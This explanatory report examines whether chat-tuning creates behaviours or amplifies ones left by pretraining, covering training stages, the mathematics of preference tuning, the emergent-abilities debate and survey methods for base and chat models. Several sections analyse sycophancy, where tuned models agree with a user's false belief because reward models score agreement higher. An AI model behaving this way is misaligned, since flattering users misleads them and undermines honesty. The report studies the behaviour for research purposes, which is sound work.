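# Base models and chat-tuned models: does fine-tuning create new behaviour or reveal what pretraining left?

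## Base models, chat-tuned models and the three questions about them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Developers train the network in two phases. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a *base model*, which can continue text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. Post-training on a far smaller body of conversations and graded replies then turns the base model into a *chat-tuned model*, the kind used in public chatbots.

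Researchers now give these systems psychology-style tests for reasoning biases, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's view because the user holds it), expressions of distress and reports about internal states. When a chat-tuned model shows one of these behaviours, post-training may have created it, or pretraining may already have left it in the network. Deciding between the two requires some knowledge of what happens at each stage.

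### How developers make a chat model

The stages are easiest to follow in a model whose makers published all of them. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the network saved at successive points in training) for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

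Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. About 76 per cent of the text came from web pages, nearly 14 per cent from academic documents, 7 per cent from computer code, and the rest from mathematics pages, scientific papers and encyclopedias. At each position, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable in that context. The training signal comes from the text itself, and nobody labels anything as true, polite or helpful. Because the text comes from many writers, predicting it well means continuing an angry forum post angrily and a textbook soberly.

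Many developers then add *mid-training* on selected data. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the term has no standard definition. They use it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than the former and longer than the latter, in which developers mix specialised text with general text. Olmo 3 was mid-trained on 100 billion tokens, of which roughly a fifth was mathematics, a fifth code, 14 per cent questions with answers, 8 per cent worked reasoning, 6 per cent instructions with responses, and most of the remainder filtered web pages. Ettinger and colleagues included the instructions to prepare the model for post-training. Developers still train the model to predict the next token during this phase, and they still call the result a base model, although it has by then seen some chat-like text.

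Post-training begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The model is trained on example conversations to raise the probability of each token in the given reply, so it is still learning by imitation. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat-tuned version, the team used about 2.15 million prompts, including some 300,000 from real users' chats, several hundred thousand on mathematics and code, about 228,000 on using software tools and 110,000 on safety. SFT uses much less text than pretraining. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) gives an example of 0.6 billion SFT tokens and 4 trillion pretraining tokens, a ratio of about 1 to 6,700. Šekrst adds that somebody chose what went into the SFT data, whereas nobody can explain why a particular sentence is in a web-scale corpus.

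SFT trains the model only on replies to imitate, and *preference tuning* adds replies to avoid. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. Their choices are used to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer. The language model then writes its own replies, and training makes those that the reward model scores highly more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The next section gives the formula.

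Preference pairs can be made without human judges. Ettinger and colleagues applied DPO with about 260,000 prompts, and in many of their pairs the better reply is the output of a large model and the worse one the output of a small model from the same family. In other pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the candidates. The model learns from the differences between the two replies, which can include differences nobody meant to teach. Before filtering, the preferred reply was more than 500 tokens longer in about a fifth of the pairs. Models often pick up such a length bias along with the intended lesson, so the team capped the gap at 100 tokens in the conversational part of the data.

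Many recipes end with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. *Tulu 3* (2024), a post-training recipe whose data Olmo 3 partly reuses, places this stage after SFT and DPO and rewards an answer only when a checker confirms that it is correct. The Olmo 3 team used about 172,000 prompts for the Instruct model. Programs compared mathematical answers with a reference, ran code against test cases and checked whether replies obeyed the constraints in the prompt, while a language model scored general chat replies from 0 to 1. The model being trained writes several replies to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. Nobody supplies a reply to imitate, so each step can strengthen or weaken only what the model already produces at least some of the time.

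Real training histories can be more complicated than this order suggests. The SFT of Olmo 3 Instruct started from a sibling model instead of the base model, and that sibling had already gone through SFT on more than 2.2 million prompts with written-out reasoning. A difference between Olmo 3's base model and its chat-tuned model could therefore come from either of two rounds of SFT, a round of DPO or a round of reinforcement learning.

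### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Given the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?", a base model might continue, "How do I stop the shell from cracking? Our readers send in these questions every spring, and this week our cookery editor answers them." A chat-tuned model might reply, "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten to twelve for a hard one." (Both outputs are invented.) The base model's continuation is a reasonable guess about a web page that opens with that question. As Šekrst remarks, questions in the training text often precede more questions. The continuation doesn't show that the base model hasn't learned the cooking time, and the model may well give it if the same question opens a page of questions with answers.

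The two outputs differ in propensity but may not differ in capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but leans towards a certain age or gender when it hands out responsibilities. Its rosters are then unfair or inefficient, although it produces excellent ones when age and gender play no part.

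They also give the difference a mathematical form. In the standard model of test scores, the probability of success on an item rises steadily with ability:

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here $\theta$ is the ability, $b$ the difficulty of the item, $a$ the steepness of the curve, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, both too much and too little can cause failure, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

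$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the range in which the system succeeds, and $A$ rescales the result so that its peak is 1. If $b_u$ goes to infinity, the second factor becomes 1 and the ordinary ability curve returns. One of their items offers $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, or a 1 per cent chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A system that is too risk-averse takes the certain $10 and one that is too risk-seeking takes the chance of $500, though either may be able to calculate the averages correctly.

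A wrong answer alone does not show whether a model was unable to do better or just tended to do something else. The problem is worse with base models, because their behaviour depends heavily on the kind of document the prompt resembles, so a description of a base model's propensity means little without the prompt.

### Why researchers use psychological tests

Ordinary benchmarks count correct answers, but much of what people want to know about a chatbot has no correct answer. Psychologists have spent a century building tests for tendencies, with theories of what the tests measure and, often, human results for comparison. Romero and colleagues draw on these tests for a list of 28 propensities, including risk aversion, neuroticism, agreeableness and the need for power. Whether such tests can be applied to models is open to dispute. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field,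 Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) list several difficulties: a model may have met the test items during training, its answers can shift with the wording of the prompt, which casts doubt on whether it has stable traits, and a word such as "personality" may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. They use the names of traits as labels for regular patterns in a model's output and do not claim that the model has experiences. This report does the same. "Expressed distress" means text of the kind a distressed person might write, and "neuroticism" means a pattern of answers to a questionnaire; neither term implies that the model has feelings or that it lacks them. Ye and colleagues also note that evaluation research deals mostly with fine-tuned models, since those are the ones the public uses. Tests of fine-tuned models cannot by themselves show what the base model would have done.

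### Three claims that people run together

"The fine-tuning did it" can mean at least three things. The *jump* claim is that the behaviour changed by far more than the amount of extra training would lead one to expect. The *artefact* claim is that the fine-tuning procedure or data produced the behaviour, and that a fair test would not have detected it in the base model. The third claim is that weak and strong models show the behaviour alike, so it does not depend on capability.

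The three questions are easy to confuse. Someone might see a large difference between a base model and its chat-tuned version, conclude that tuning created the behaviour, and then infer that the model's size doesn't matter. Neither inference is valid, and three invented cases show why.

Translation on request could jump after fine-tuning without being new or independent of capability. Suppose that a base model, given a French sentence and a bare instruction to translate it, usually continues with another exercise, but after SFT on a few hundred examples it translates nearly every time. The behaviour existed before SFT, because the base model already translated whenever the text set French lines beside English ones. It also depends on capability, because stronger models translate better.

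An artefact of fine-tuning can appear gradually. Suppose a company tunes its models to end every answer on tax law with a reference in a private filing code that appears in no public text. No base model produces the code unless the prompt spells it out. The share of answers with a correct reference rises steadily with the number of training examples, and more capable models make fewer mistakes. The behaviour is new, but it appeared without a jump and depends on capability.

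A behaviour can be independent of capability even if tuning neither created it nor changed it much. Suppose, for example, that base models of every skill level choose 7 about a third of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, and that their chat-tuned versions do so slightly more often.

The capability claim makes sense only among models that can understand the test questions, because a model too weak to follow them will give answers close to noise. A behaviour that seems to appear with size may therefore appear only because larger models can understand the question.

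Which claim is true matters to a developer who wants to remove a behaviour. If tuning created the behaviour, changing the tuning data or the way the judge grades replies should remove it. If the behaviour comes from pretraining, more tuning may suppress it only when the model answers as an assistant and leave it available under other prompts.

The following sections group the evidence by study design, beginning with theory and the problem of how to put the same question fairly to both kinds of model. They then cover series of models of different sizes and generations, followed by matched pairs (a base model and the chat-tuned model made from it, given the same test) and checkpoints from successive stages of training. After that, they cover studies of the network's internal workings and experiments that keep the base model fixed and change only the fine-tuning.

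## What a gradual or a sudden change would show

Preference tuning has the clearest mathematical theory of any stage of post-training. The theory predicts how often a model should produce a behaviour after tuning, based on how often it did so before. It also explains how a steady change in the model's probabilities can look sudden to someone who records only its answers.

### How preference tuning reweights a model's replies

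A developer who trained a language model only to earn a high reward would ruin it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best solution to that problem is a model that writes its single highest-scoring reply every time. Even a flawless reward would lead there, since any probability left on a second-best reply lowers the average. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, and train the model to maximise

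$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi_0)$$

Here $x$ is a reply and $r(x)$ is its reward. The model in training is $\pi$, the model before this stage is $\pi_0$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over replies that $\pi$ writes. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x))$ over those same replies. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and becomes large when $\pi$ often writes replies that $\pi_0$ would almost never have written. The number $\beta$ sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given divergence.

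Korbak and colleagues show that one distribution maximises this objective:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Each reply's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The constant $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the Bayesian reading, $\pi_0$ is a prior belief about what to write, the exponential factor is evidence from the reward, and $\pi^*$ is the updated belief. A smaller $\beta$ gives the evidence more weight.

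When two replies $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt are compared, $Z$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

The left side is the log-odds of $a$ against $b$, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Ideal preference tuning adds the reward difference, divided by $\beta$, to the earlier model's log-odds. A reply with an initial probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward. Ordinary language models never assign exactly zero to any text, so any reply could become likely with a large enough reward advantage. A reply that starts at one in a million needs a far larger advantage than one that starts at one in fifty.

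DPO uses the same equation in reverse. If the tuned model has the ideal form, the reward difference between two replies must equal $\beta$ times the change in their log-odds. DPO puts that expression into a standard model of pairwise choice, the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the previous section. Training then minimises

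$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. The change in log-odds thus takes the place of the reward model's scores.

Real training departs from the ideal in several ways. The formula lets the probabilities for each prompt take any value, but a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change made for one alters its replies to others. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target, for instance because the reward model is a poor proxy for what people want, and failing to reach the target in training. The penalty may also matter less than its place in the formula suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set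 distance from where it started. At that distance, a model trained with the penalty scores higher on the reward model but no higher on the true reward.

Which model serves as $\pi_0$ matters most for the question of what tuning creates. In Olmo 3, DPO came after SFT, so $\pi_0$ was already a chat-tuned model, and the formula does not describe the step from the base model to SFT. SFT has a different target, which Korbak and colleagues describe as reducing the divergence from the distribution of the training examples. That target does not include the model's earlier probabilities, so with enough examples, SFT could make a reply common even if the base model gave it a negligible chance. Preference tuning near its ideal can do so only by incurring a larger penalty the rarer the reply was under $\pi_0$.

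### A reply that starts at 2 per cent

Suppose a user states a false belief and the model can reply only by agreeing or by correcting the user. Before tuning, the agreeing (sycophantic) reply has a probability of 2 per cent. The reward model scores it higher than the correction, and $s$ is the difference between the two scores divided by $\beta$. The odds of agreeing start at 2 to 98, and tuning multiplies them by $e^s$.

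| $s$ | Probability of the sycophantic reply | Log-odds | Most likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | −3.9 | correction |
| 2 | 13% | −1.9 | correction |
| 3 | 29% | −0.9 | correction |
| 4 | 53% | 0.1 | agreement |
| 6 | 89% | 2.1 | agreement |

As $s$ increases, the log-odds rise in a straight line and the probability follows an S-shaped curve. The most likely reply stays the same until $s$ reaches about 3.9 (the natural logarithm of 49), then switches to the sycophantic one. Many evaluations record only the most likely reply. They would give a sycophancy rate of zero at $s = 3$, although nearly a third of sampled replies would be sycophantic, and 100 per cent at $s = 4$, although barely more than half would be. Across many prompts with different starting probabilities, the switches would come at different values of $s$, so the overall rate would rise more gradually than the result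 for any one prompt. When a model changes its answer under pressure from a user, which a later section covers, it can be crossing a threshold of this kind.

Sampling many replies gives a better picture but cannot rule out low rates. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no case in 300 samples is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent. Three hundred clean samples therefore make a rate much above 1 per cent unlikely, but a model with a rate of 0.1 per cent would also produce no cases about three times in four. A report that a behaviour is "absent" from a base model means only that its rate was below what the test could detect. At $s = 6$, tuning would raise a rate of 0.1 per cent to 29 per cent. A researcher who found no cases in 300 replies before tuning and 86 in 300 afterwards might well conclude that tuning had created the behaviour, when it had only multiplied the odds of something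 already there.

Researchers with access to the model's probabilities can avoid the limit by directly computing the probability of a particular sycophantic reply. The result applies only to that wording, and the model may agree in many other ways.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Since 2022 researchers have argued over a similar problem that involves model size instead of tuning pressure. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. In their typical example, performance stays near chance over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters,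 and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

In one example, fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and it helped only at around 100 billion. Another group soon obtained instruction-following from smaller models with a different architecture, so the threshold is not universal. But the example shows that the effect of tuning can depend on the model's size, so a behaviour found only in large chat-tuned models may need both the size and the tuning.

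Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the method of scoring produced most of these jumps. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, the success rate goes from 0.1 per cent to 35 per cent to 90 per cent, while the average number of correct steps goes from 5 to 9 to 9.9. If only perfect answers count, the weakest model therefore scores almost nothing, although it gets half the steps right. Multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too, because a model gets no marks on a question until the correct option becomes the most probable one, and then it gets full marks, just as the recorded reply switched in the sycophancy example.

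To test whether sudden jumps in ability depend on the choice of score, Schaeffer and colleagues scored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers in two ways. The jump appeared when only perfect answers counted and disappeared when they counted wrong digits. With many more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on perfect answers, so their apparent scores of zero were partly due to having too few problems. Schaeffer and colleagues also reviewed published claims about BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests. Two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities. The LaMDA models' jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model assigns to the options.

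Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this when they found, on six BIG-Bench tasks, that the probability small models assigned to the correct answers rose with model size while accuracy was still near chance. They considered the explanation incomplete because sudden gains also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers in which small errors multiply, and because it did not predict the size at which accuracy would rise sharply.

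In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the dispute, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object to the smooth score that Schaeffer and colleagues chose for arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. An answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000, so counting wrong digits may not measure arithmetic ability. This is a fair criticism of the score, but Schaeffer and colleagues' main point still holds, because the outputs were improving in some respect before accuracy did. The survey's stronger objection is that Wei and colleagues had found four tasks, including French-to-English translation and modular arithmetic, on which performance jumped even when the score gave partial credit.

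Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, used smoother measures that do track the right answer. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested checkpoints throughout pretraining. On two collections of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, all three sizes stayed at chance until the pretraining loss (the average error in predicting the next token) fell to about 2.2. On the exam questions, the probability of the correct option began to rise at the same point as accuracy. The Brier score started to improve earlier, although Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance on the task. The curves bend and then climb gradually rather than jumping. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed alike, which suggests that size is only a rough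 stand-in for capability.

Chance in training can also produce jumps. Developers usually train one model per size, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small networks at each size to add numbers. They varied only the random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, and tested the networks on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned a general method and those that had not. Once the networks had the minimum capacity for the task, the share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but a curve drawn through one run per size could jump from the lower cluster to the upper. The clusters remained when the team replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

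Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, with 80 different seeds, and trained each version further on a mixture of exam questions and news. When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most versions scored near zero because they did not give valid multiple-choice answers. At 10 per cent, some still failed in this way, while others scored 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing, or higher. Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored roughly 25 per cent or higher. The probabilities of the correct answers also formed clusters. Much of the sudden change in this experiment was in the ability to answer in the required format. Post-training teaches chat models to do this, so a sudden gain between a base model and its chat-tuned version could reflect format alone.

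Other recent work finds abrupt changes under smooth measures. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), as Berti and colleagues summarise it, trained models on web text mixed with some invented biographies. How well the models learned the biographies changed sharply as model size grew, and also as the share of biographies grew. Both transitions appeared in validation loss, a continuous measure. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, both during training and across model sizes. It also produced a capability earlier than the model would normally have acquired it by altering a handful of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. This is evidence of a real change in the network, because altering a few parts reproduced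 it.

Changes during pretraining can also reverse. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes "mode-hopping", in which a model's performance on certain tests of generalisation repeatedly rises and falls. The swings remained when performance was measured as the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, while scores on ten common datasets stayed stable. Two checkpoints could therefore differ a good deal even if no lasting change occurred between them.

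A smooth curve can also hide abrupt changes. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares the log-probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical versions of the same sentence. For most grammatical rules, the gap between the two widened during the same stretch of training in which accuracy rose. Performance on different rules improved at different times, while the overall training loss fell smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes a theory that would explain this pattern. A model may learn many separate units of skill, each abruptly, but at different times because some occur more often in the training text than others. Their combined loss would then fall smoothly.

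Studies of large numbers of models have given less support to sudden jumps. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of two sets of models from a public leaderboard, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. Performance did not change sharply with model size on any of the twelve benchmarks. Base models differed significantly from post-trained ones, but the kinds of post-training did not differ from one another. However, models on a leaderboard vary in data, architecture and training as well as size, which would blur a threshold that was sharp within any one family.

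Some researchers think performance curves are the wrong evidence for emergence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, notes that the field uses "emergence" both for sudden jumps in accuracy and for abilities that nobody explicitly trained. According to Berti and colleagues, the three hold that neither a gradual nor a sudden curve can settle whether an ability is emergent, and that researchers must instead find a compact mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends more modest checks. Before claiming emergence, researchers should switch to a continuous score, separate easy from hard questions, vary the prompts, remove worked examples from them and look for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

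All-or-nothing scoring and short tests explain many of the jumps reported in 2022, but some abrupt changes remain after correcting for both. These are mostly changes in capabilities, and they occurred during pretraining or further training of the same kind. They show that networks can change abruptly, but whether a tendency such as sycophancy does so in post-training is a separate question. A later section covers the sudden changes that some teams have found during narrow fine-tuning.

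### When preference tuning amplifies sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) goes beyond the two-reply example and formally analyses when preference tuning makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. It starts from the same reweighting formula, but its $\beta$ multiplies the reward, whereas Korbak's divides it. The equations below use Korbak's version.

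The account rests on strong assumptions. Tuning reaches the ideal distribution exactly, for every prompt. The reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons and can represent any pattern of scores. The model before tuning gives some probability to each reply under consideration, and in the simplest version every reply either agrees with the false belief or does not. The change in the probability of agreement is then

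$$\frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p_1$ is the earlier model's probability of agreeing and $p_0$ its probability of not agreeing. The term $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing replies, weighted by how often the earlier model writes them, $m_0$ is the same average over the others, and $Z$ is the average over all replies. In the example above at $s = 4$, with the correction's reward set to zero, $p_1 p_0$ is 0.0196, $m_1$ is 54.6, $m_0$ is 1 and $Z$ is 2.07. The change comes to 51 percentage points, which takes the rate from 2 to 53 per cent.

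Sycophancy rises exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. The size of the change also depends on the factor $p_1 p_0$, which is close to zero when the earlier model almost always corrects the user or almost always agrees. A given reward gap then has little effect unless the optimisation pressure is strong. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create one. Under their assumptions, the sycophantic replies must already have some probability, and the bias towards them must come from the reward.

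When the pressure is weak, the condition is simply that sycophancy rises if agreeing replies have a higher mean reward than the others. When it is strong, a few very high scores can dominate. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while corrections score 0 nine times in ten and 5 the tenth time. Corrections then average 0.5, so weak tuning increases sycophancy. Once $1/\beta$ passes about 0.3, the rare high-scoring corrections have enough weight to push sycophancy below its starting level. More pressure can therefore reverse the direction of the change, and a study that compares only a lightly tuned model with a heavily tuned one could miss the rise in between.

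Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the people who compare replies. Using the Bradley–Terry model, they calculate the log-odds that a rater prefers an agreeing reply to a correcting one, then average them over such pairs. If the model fits the raters' choices, the mean reward favours agreement exactly when this average is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the average must exceed a margin that depends on the misfit. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower mean reward. For example, if 90 per cent of agreeing replies beat a correction 70 per cent of the time, and the other 10 per cent are so bad that they win once in 10,000, agreement wins 63 per cent of comparisons. Its mean reward is still lower, because the log-odds for the worst replies are negative enough to pull the average below zero.

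Shapira and colleagues first tested whether reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with the user. They took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test and added pressure from the user, such as a wrong guess offered with "I think the answer is". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing replies had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Some of that gap may come from style, since a model told to support the user may also write more warmly or with fewer hedges, and the team did not control for length or sentiment. The accurate replies scored higher on most prompts, so training with such a reward model could increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it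 on others.

They next checked whether the gap predicts a change in behaviour. In best-of-$N$ selection, a model writes $N$ replies to a prompt and the one with the highest reward is kept, so a larger $N$ means more pressure towards high reward. The sycophancy rate rose with $N$ on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. In a separate comparison, a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than the SFT model it came from.

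These results support the predicted direction of change. However, the theory's "base policy" is any model that preference tuning starts from, and in both tests that model had already been instruction-tuned. The tests therefore cannot show whether the initial tendency to agree came from pretraining or from SFT. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop the increase, which would return the model only to the level of sycophancy it had before preference tuning.

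### What each pattern would indicate

A matched pair of base and tuned models gives only two points, which cannot show whether the change between them was gradual or sudden. To find out, researchers need checkpoints saved during tuning, and they need to measure log-odds as well as answers. The choice of scale affects what counts as a large change. Moves from 2 to 50 per cent and from 50 to 98 per cent are the same distance in log-odds, though the first may look like a new behaviour appearing and the second like an existing one strengthening.

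The table lists five patterns that studies could find, with the most natural reading of each and a rival explanation the study would have to rule out.

| Pattern | What it would indicate | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise with size in base models | Pretraining leaves the behaviour in the model, and it depends on capability. | Small models answer at random because they cannot follow the question; the tendency itself may not grow. |
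| Flat in base models, present after tuning at every size | Tuning produced the behaviour, and capability makes little difference to it. | The base models had it at a rate below what the test could detect, or the prompt did not suit them. |
| Present after tuning and growing with size | Tuning brings the behaviour out, and more capable models show it more strongly. | The developer tuned the larger models on different data or pushed them harder towards reward. |
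| A jump in choices but not in log-odds | A steady shift carried the preferred answer across a threshold. | The average log-odds hide abrupt changes on single questions that came at different times. |
| A jump in both choices and log-odds | The model changed abruptly, perhaps because a new internal mechanism formed. | The checkpoints were too far apart to catch a fast but steady change or, in a comparison of sizes, one training run was lucky. |

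## How to ask a base model and a chat-tuned model the same question

Suppose a researcher gives both models the questionnaire item "I worry about small mistakes", with a scale from 1 to 5. The chat-tuned model may write "2", while the base model may continue the questionnaire with another item, such as "I find it hard to relax". If the researcher's program counts missing answers as zero or fills them in at random, the base model still gets a score, which can make it seem to lack the trait.

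### When a central score means no answer

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, ran 11 political orientation tests ten times each on each of 24 chat-tuned models, and also tested five base models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 2 families. Most chat-tuned models scored left of centre on most tests. The base models scored close to the centre, but their scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of a fake model that picked its answers at random. The difference between the two groups therefore may not show that tuning gave the models their politics.

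On average, 42 per cent of the base models' replies contained no valid answer, compared with 11 per cent for the chat-tuned models. The base models often wrote something incoherent, while GPT-4, a chat-tuned model, gave no valid answer a third of the time, mostly because it declined to state political preferences. Rozado's program tried each item up to ten times, which can hide these failures. If every attempt failed independently 42 per cent of the time, only about 2 items in 10,000 would end up without a valid answer. The base models' answers that counted as valid were also doubtful. The program that sorted replies into the allowed answers matched Rozado's own reading for only 56 per cent of a sample from base models, compared with 93 per cent of a sample from chat-tuned models. He calls the base-model results inconclusive.

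A person can score near the centre of a political test by holding moderate views or strong views that cancel out. A base model can also score near the centre by answering at random.

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, returned to the question with three methods that don't require the model to pick an option. He had models write policy recommendations and comments on 290 politicians, judges and journalists. He compared the models' vocabulary with that of Democratic and Republican members of the US Congress, and used another model to judge the political lean of the recommendations and the sentiment of the comments. On all three measures, the base models leaned slightly left, much less than the chat-tuned ones. On three questionnaires, the base models again scored near the centre. Rozado suggests that incoherent answers added noise to the questionnaire scores,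 and warns that incoherent free text may also have distorted the other measures. The gap between base and chat-tuned models could therefore be smaller than it looks.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used six forms of each question to rely less on any single wording. It took 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires and varied each one, including a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. With 12 different instructions and 30 samples of each prompt, this gave up to 2,160 answers per statement. A model that agreed with every version would contradict itself, which made a habit of agreeing easier to distinguish from an opinion. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated strongly (0.88) with those in their training text, and the correlation was already present in most of the base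 models. The study covered only eight issues and three model families and doesn't prove that the text caused the stances, but it is evidence against the idea that political leanings first appear in tuning.

Tuning may still strengthen a model's political leanings. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's pretraining data had 1.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and its SFT data had 6.3, although a smaller share of the SFT data was political. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between an earlier OLMo model's views on US Supreme Court cases and its post-training data. But only 15 of the 32 cases had relevant documents in the instruction data, and only 10 had them in the preference data.

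### Ways to get a comparable answer

A researcher can avoid free text by *scoring fixed answers*, which means taking the probabilities that the model assigns to "1", "2", "3", "4" and "5" after the prompt and rescaling them to add up to 1. This gives every model a score on every item, but it hides how likely the model was to answer with one of those digits at all. Suppose a base model gives the five digits a combined probability of 0.1 per cent, including 0.06 per cent for "5" ("strongly agree"). The rescaled probability of "strongly agree" is 60 per cent, although the model would almost always have written something other than a digit from 1 to 5.

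The labels and order of the options also affect the scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau to 43 models. They measured each model's preference for the label "A" as

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

where $k$ is the number of options and $P(\text{A})$ is the probability of choosing whichever answer carries the label "A", averaged over different orders of the answers. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and tuning did not reduce it much. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) likewise reports that changing the order of the answers had a large effect on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In the 7-billion version, typing errors in the same questions made no significant difference.

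The usual correction is to average a model's answers over all possible orders of the options. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this, the base models' answers became almost uniform on every question, regardless of model size, while the chat-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question. A model that always picks "A" would also produce a uniform result, because each option appears under that label equally often. Averaging therefore removes the effect of the label but doesn't show whether the model had a real preference among the options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also note, citing other work, that multiple-choice answers may differ from what a model writes freely.

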